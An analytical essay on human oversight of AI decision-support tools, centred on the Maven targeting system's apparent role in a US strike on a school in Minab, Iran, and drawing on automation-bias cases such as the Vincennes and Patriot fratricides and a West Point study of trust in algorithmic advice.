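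The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) gives the example of a tool that police in Durham, in the north of England, used to predict whether suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decision but often followed the tool's prediction. This doesn't prove automation bias, since they may have agreed with it for good reasons. As a precaution, the EDPS recommends that if staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, their organisation should treat the system as though it made the decisions itself.

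The Act's rule that two people must separately verify a remote identification could help, but only if they make different mistakes. If each wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4%. If the same lookalikes fool both of them, both will confirm close to 20%. Verifying separately at least prevents one person from copying the other, and copying may have been part of the problem for Skitka's pairs of students.

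Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. An organisation could measure the share its reviewers catch by inserting known errors into their work and counting those they find, provided it stops the errors from affecting anyone. The Act excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it would not require even basic oversight of them.

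## Military targeting and the Minab school strike

The AI Act excludes military systems, so armed forces largely decide for themselves, within the law of war, how people check a machine's proposals. The main American targeting system is the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. US Central Command (Centcom), the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, used it to plan the opening attack on Iran on 28 February 2026. Missiles in that attack hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 100 children.

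### From data to a list of targets

Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals in one display. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), Bloomberg's investigation of the strike, carried by the Los Angeles Times, reports that Maven has more than 150 data inputs. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes how developers trained some of Maven's algorithms on drone and satellite footage to detect objects such as vehicles.

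*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that staff plan strikes in Maven by clicking and dragging items on a screen. Maven can suggest targets and help staff choose how to hit them, including which fuel and munitions to use. Accounts differ on what Anthropic's language model Claude does within Maven. Albergotti says it scans and summarises documents, while Military Times reports that it ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. If Claude does provide rankings and legal justifications, officers may only have to agree with an assessment that they would have to form themselves if they had only a summary.

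The proposed targets then go to intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeteers (who match weapons to targets), lawyers and commanders. They all take part in the "kill chain", the military's term for the steps from first intelligence to launch.

The source of mistakes depends on the kind of target. To find a moving missile launcher, the software has to recognise it in an image. Military Times cites Pentagon figures, published in 2024, in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and human analysts 84%. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's figure fell below 30%. The software may well have improved since then. These figures have little bearing on a fixed site such as a naval base, because an analyst has usually classified it long before and the software starts from that label.

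Commanders have good reasons to want such a tool. A launcher may fire while staff are still comparing records, and could kill soldiers or civilians within its range. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a comparison in which 20 people with Maven matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. The comparison doesn't show how many of the chosen targets were right. Commanders could use the time saved to check doubtful targets more carefully or to strike more targets, much as ships' captains used radar to go faster.

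### The Vincennes and the Patriot batteries

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser's crew were fighting Iranian gunboats and mistook the airliner for a fighter descending towards them. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the official investigation, examined data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system, which showed that the airliner had been climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor. Fogarty concluded that stress and the crew's unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major part in the mistake.

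Kahn and colleagues use the case as an example of algorithm aversion, in which the crew rejected the machine's correct identification. Fogarty's account differs slightly, suggesting that the crew misread or misreported the plane's height and signals in a way that fitted the attack they expected.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March, one battery's system classified a returning British Tornado as an incoming anti-radar missile. The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired and killed both airmen aboard. On 2 April, Patriot missiles brought down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

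A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Patriot worked largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. This makes sense under heavy missile attack, but over 30 days the batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken just one sortie in 4,000 for a missile, it would have raised about ten false alarms, slightly more than the nine real missiles. Telling crews to trust their systems more, which might have helped on the Vincennes, would have made the Patriot crews more dangerous.

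### A school with an old label

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab stood on land that was once part of a naval base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, shows that a wall separating the school from the base went up between 2013 and 2016. By then the watchtowers had gone, and the site had three public entrances and a sports field, according to Straight Arrow News' *Report finds targeting mistake led to US strike on Iran girls’ school*. Bloomberg describes a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website.

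American records still classified the site as an IRGC facility. Bloomberg reports that an intelligence analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019 and logged them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains that this database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and that its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

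Old imagery is probably not the whole explanation. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then, the walls and playground had been visible from above for at least a year. If that date is right, either nobody looked closely at the imagery or somebody saw the changes and did not question the label.

Counts of the dead differ. Bloomberg gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died, but did not present this as a final count. The prosecutor in Minab gave a total of 156 in April. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*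 (DeCamp, 2026) lists those 156 as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a school bus driver and a technician from a nearby clinic. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) carried an early figure of at least 175 from Iranian state media.

### How the site passed review

Sources including officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that the Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalise targets. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The New Indian Express, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, writes that staff had only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets.

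The IRGC's navy was high on Centcom's list. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets in earlier conflicts, but much of that work took several minutes with Maven.

The table sets out what is publicly known about the main opportunities to catch the error.

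| Check | What happened at Minab | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting of the underlying intelligence, which is optional | Centcom reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested this check | The Decoder |
| Comparison of old and new images by computer | Unclear whether anyone requested it | Albergotti |
| Reviews by analysts, lawyers and commanders | Confidence in the military label stayed high throughout | The New Indian Express |
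| Review by Centcom's civilian-harm team | The team did not review the site | Los Angeles Times |

The human reviews added little protection if every reviewer relied on the same label. A lawyer can judge whether an attack on a naval facility would be lawful, but she won't discover that a building labelled as one is a school unless she has other information about it.

The civilian-harm team might have supplied that information, since its work included mapping the civilians and civilian buildings around a target. But Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut most such units in the Pentagon, and Centcom's team had gone from ten people to one. Officials told Bloomberg that the team had also been deliberately left out of planning. Its review had become routine but was not mandatory. Nobody knows whether it would have caught the mistake.

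A hypothetical example shows how much the pace and the staff cuts could matter. Suppose an old target list has 1,000 sites, about five of which have since changed use, and checking each site against a recent image and the web takes half an hour. Checking the whole list would take 500 hours, which is just over four days for ten people on 12-hour shifts, or about six weeks for one person. A large headquarters could find the extra people, so a deadline of a few days would not have made a basic check impossible. Analysts could also have checked many of the fixed sites long before the deadline.

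Some Centcom staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though Bloomberg could not establish why. If they took the lack of a warning to mean that the record was sound, they made an error of omission, a form of automation bias. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in Maven or for checking the intelligence for flaws, and that nothing showed its software had caused the mistake. People familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but added that users often develop their own understanding of what such tools do. A date beside each label, showing when someone last confirmed the site's use, would have made the staff's assumption easier to question.

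In July, Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) cited CNN for the more serious claim that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence on targets in Iran. Press TV is owned by the Iranian state, so its version needs independent confirmation. If the claim is correct, commanders went ahead despite a warning, which is a different failure from trusting a system that gave none.

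### People, old data and Maven's recommendation

In March, Albergotti reported that humans, not AI, were to blame. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign told him that analysts had overlooked changes in the satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argued that AI would be unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have found the school. Six months later, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site and that some staff had relied too much on the system.

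Both accounts trace the error to an out-of-date record that people had failed to correct. Bloomberg's account is the better evidence about Maven's role because its sources were closer to the investigation, whereas much of Albergotti's article describes what would normally have happened to such a target. But Bloomberg's account still depends on anonymous officials, and outsiders can't compare what they said with the investigation's report.

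It is also unclear whether "recommended" means that Maven picked the site out of a much larger database or that it ranked sites planners had already chosen because they belonged to the IRGC's navy. In the second case, planners without Maven might have struck the school too. A slower process might have left the school off the first day's list, but this would have saved it only if someone had corrected the record before a later strike. The military has made this kind of mistake before. Straight Arrow News notes that in 1999, outdated maps and poor intelligence methods led to an American air strike on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that killed three people.

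Albergotti is probably right that AI could have caught the error. A program instructed to search for schools near every target might have found this one through its website. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. But there is no public evidence that Maven ran such a check on the Minab site, and Centcom's use of AI can't be defended by pointing to what it might have caught with different instructions.

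Nobody has reported that the software launched the attack by itself. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Centcom, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. But a person could have approved the attack without anyone questioning the record.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's Project Maven, criticized the command more harshly. According to The Decoder, he sees no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs. By that account, the skill needed to question an old target was already scarce when the Iran campaign began.

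Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* reports that the UN mission concluded that the school was the intended point of impact. This suggests that the missiles went where planners had sent them and that the mistake was in the choice of target. In its non-binding report, the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Centcom, had told Congress in May that the school was on an active IRGC missile base, which is hard to reconcile with the school's separate walls and public entrances.

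The Pentagon has not published its own findings. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the full report had been nearly complete for several months. In mid-October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the Pentagon planned to delay the release until after the elections, and that draft laws in Congress would force it to hand the report over. On 22 November, 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item that relays The Atlantic, said the causes of the strike were still undisclosed.

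### Cadets and members of the public

Kahn and colleagues tested whether future officers trust advice about targets too much or too little. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, a US Army officer academy, took part in their survey experiment. Each cadet identified a target in an imaginary military task, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were similar in age and education and had done the same task in an earlier study.

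The researchers thought officers might lean on software because they need to act quickly, or might use it more carefully because they learn about AI and expect to rely on it in combat. They found that the cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated, meaning it more closely matched the quality of the advice.

Training may explain this, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The academy selects its cadets, and the comparison group came from several countries where attitudes to AI may differ. The course director invited 529 cadets, and 45% completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. Those who volunteered may have been more interested in the subject than the rest.

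We can infer little about combat from this result, because officers in combat work under time pressure and a mistake can kill people. Half the cadets finished the survey within 12 minutes, and a wrong answer hurt nobody. Time pressure could make officers check less, as it seems to have made the pathologists rely on their AI more. Fear of an enemy attack could have the same effect, while fear of killing civilians could make them check more. The survey can't show which effect would be strongest.

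The cadets also had to judge the target themselves before they saw any advice. At Minab, reviewers received a site that already had a military label and had reason to assume someone else had verified it. A more realistic test would put trained targeting staff through an exercise at wartime pace, with a few outdated records hidden in a long list, and count how many they caught.

### Early use in Syria and Somalia

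Evidence from real strikes is scarce because the military keeps most details secret. Shabibi describes one case from Syria in 2019. While American special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack that killed two men and blew off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim.

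If Barakat was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show that the people inside were enemies. Software that detects more of the vehicles near a raid can lead to more civilian deaths if soldiers treat every new vehicle as a threat.

Shabibi's main analysis, published in November 2026, concerns Somalia. Maven's algorithms arrived at an airbase there in December 2017, according to *Project Maven*, a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. Airwars reports that civilian harm increased after AI was introduced and that it found no evidence that AI had reduced harm. The second finding is easier to defend, because the timing of the increase does not show that Maven caused it.

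In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump loosened the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia, and the number of strikes then rose. More strikes under looser rules could have killed more civilians even if the software had no effect. Better reporting of deaths could also have made harm appear to rise.

Counting deaths per strike would help, but it could hide some of Maven's effect. Suppose 20 strikes a year kill ten civilians, and faster targeting then allows 40 strikes that kill 20 civilians. The rate is still one death for every two strikes, but ten more people have died. If the extra strikes happened only because of the looser rules, however, none of the ten additional deaths would be due to Maven.

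To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare the strikes Maven aided with others carried out in the same period under the same rules. They can't do this yet because the Pentagon still classifies how many of its strikes involved Maven's algorithms.
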